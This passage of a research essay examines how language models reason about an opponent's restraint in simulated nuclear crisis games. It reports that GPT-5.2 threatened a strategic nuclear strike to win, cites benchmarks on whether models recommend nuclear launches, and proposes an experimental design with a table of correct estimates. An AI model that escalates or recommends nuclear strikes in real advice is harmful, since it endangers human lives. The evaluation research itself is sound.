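Models in Payne's games also drew conclusions from an opponent's restraint. GPT-5.2 usually held back in the games without a deadline. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all of those games against the other two models. It won 75 per cent of the games with deadlines. In one of these, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and judged from an earlier unfulfilled threat that GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike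 and won.

This resembles the inference in the dice game, but each model received estimates of both sides' forces, so an opponent's restraint was mainly evidence about how willing it was to fight, not about who would win. The models may also have treated restraint as weakness, and avoided concessions, partly because Payne's instructions and scoring encouraged this. In one scenario, Payne told the models that backing down "will be interpreted as strategic weakness", and the rules of every game rewarded the side that escalated further.

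*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a simpler test. Nine models each advise the only nuclear power in a crisis. The first nine rounds of escalation are fixed, and each model makes a single decision in the tenth, when launching nuclear weapons would eliminate the opponent and end the game. Only the language of the prompt varies. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider set of decisions, including those about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

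Payne varied the scenarios and deadlines but not who could start or veto a conflict, and the ten-round test didn't vary this either. Neither was a controlled test of what a model infers from an opponent's restraint, because restraint in Payne's games came with a history of threats and losses, and every model in the ten-round test faced the same escalating opponent.

### An experiment that varies the rule

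An experiment could use the cyber and poison-gas examples. Both have three equally likely types and a fixed even split, so a model could decide in one turn. The researchers would tell each model the chances of winning, the costs and its own type, but would not mention how backing down looks. In one version either side could attack alone, and in the other both would have to agree to fight.

First, each model would face an opponent with a known plan. The researchers would ask the model to estimate its chance of winning, tell it what the opponent had chosen, and ask again. The correct estimate would rise in some cases and fall in others.

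| Situation | Correct estimate before | Opponent's plan and choice | Correct estimate after | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber forces, medium readiness, either can attack | 50% | attacks only with high readiness; held back | 70% | attack |
| Poison gas, type B, either can attack | 57% | attacks only as type A; held back | 50% | hold back |
| Cyber forces, high readiness, both must agree | 77% | agrees only with high readiness; agreed | 50% | decline |

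Testing a model on both examples would distinguish strategic inference from a general tendency to escalate. A model that always reads restraint as weakness would raise its estimate in the poison-gas case, where it should lower it, and a model that is simply cautious would hold back in the cyber case, where it should attack. In some runs, the model should also have to decide before it knows the opponent's choice, because it might draw the inference from restraint it has seen but not from restraint it has to imagine.

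The models would then play each other in the cyber example. If either can attack, conflict should happen in 56 per cent of games between naive agents and 89 per cent of games between agents that draw the inference. If both must agree, the rates should be 11 per cent and zero. About a hundred games under each rule would be enough to tell these rates apart. Further runs could pair copies of one model, inform only one player, or let the players vote on the confirmation rule before and after they learn their types.
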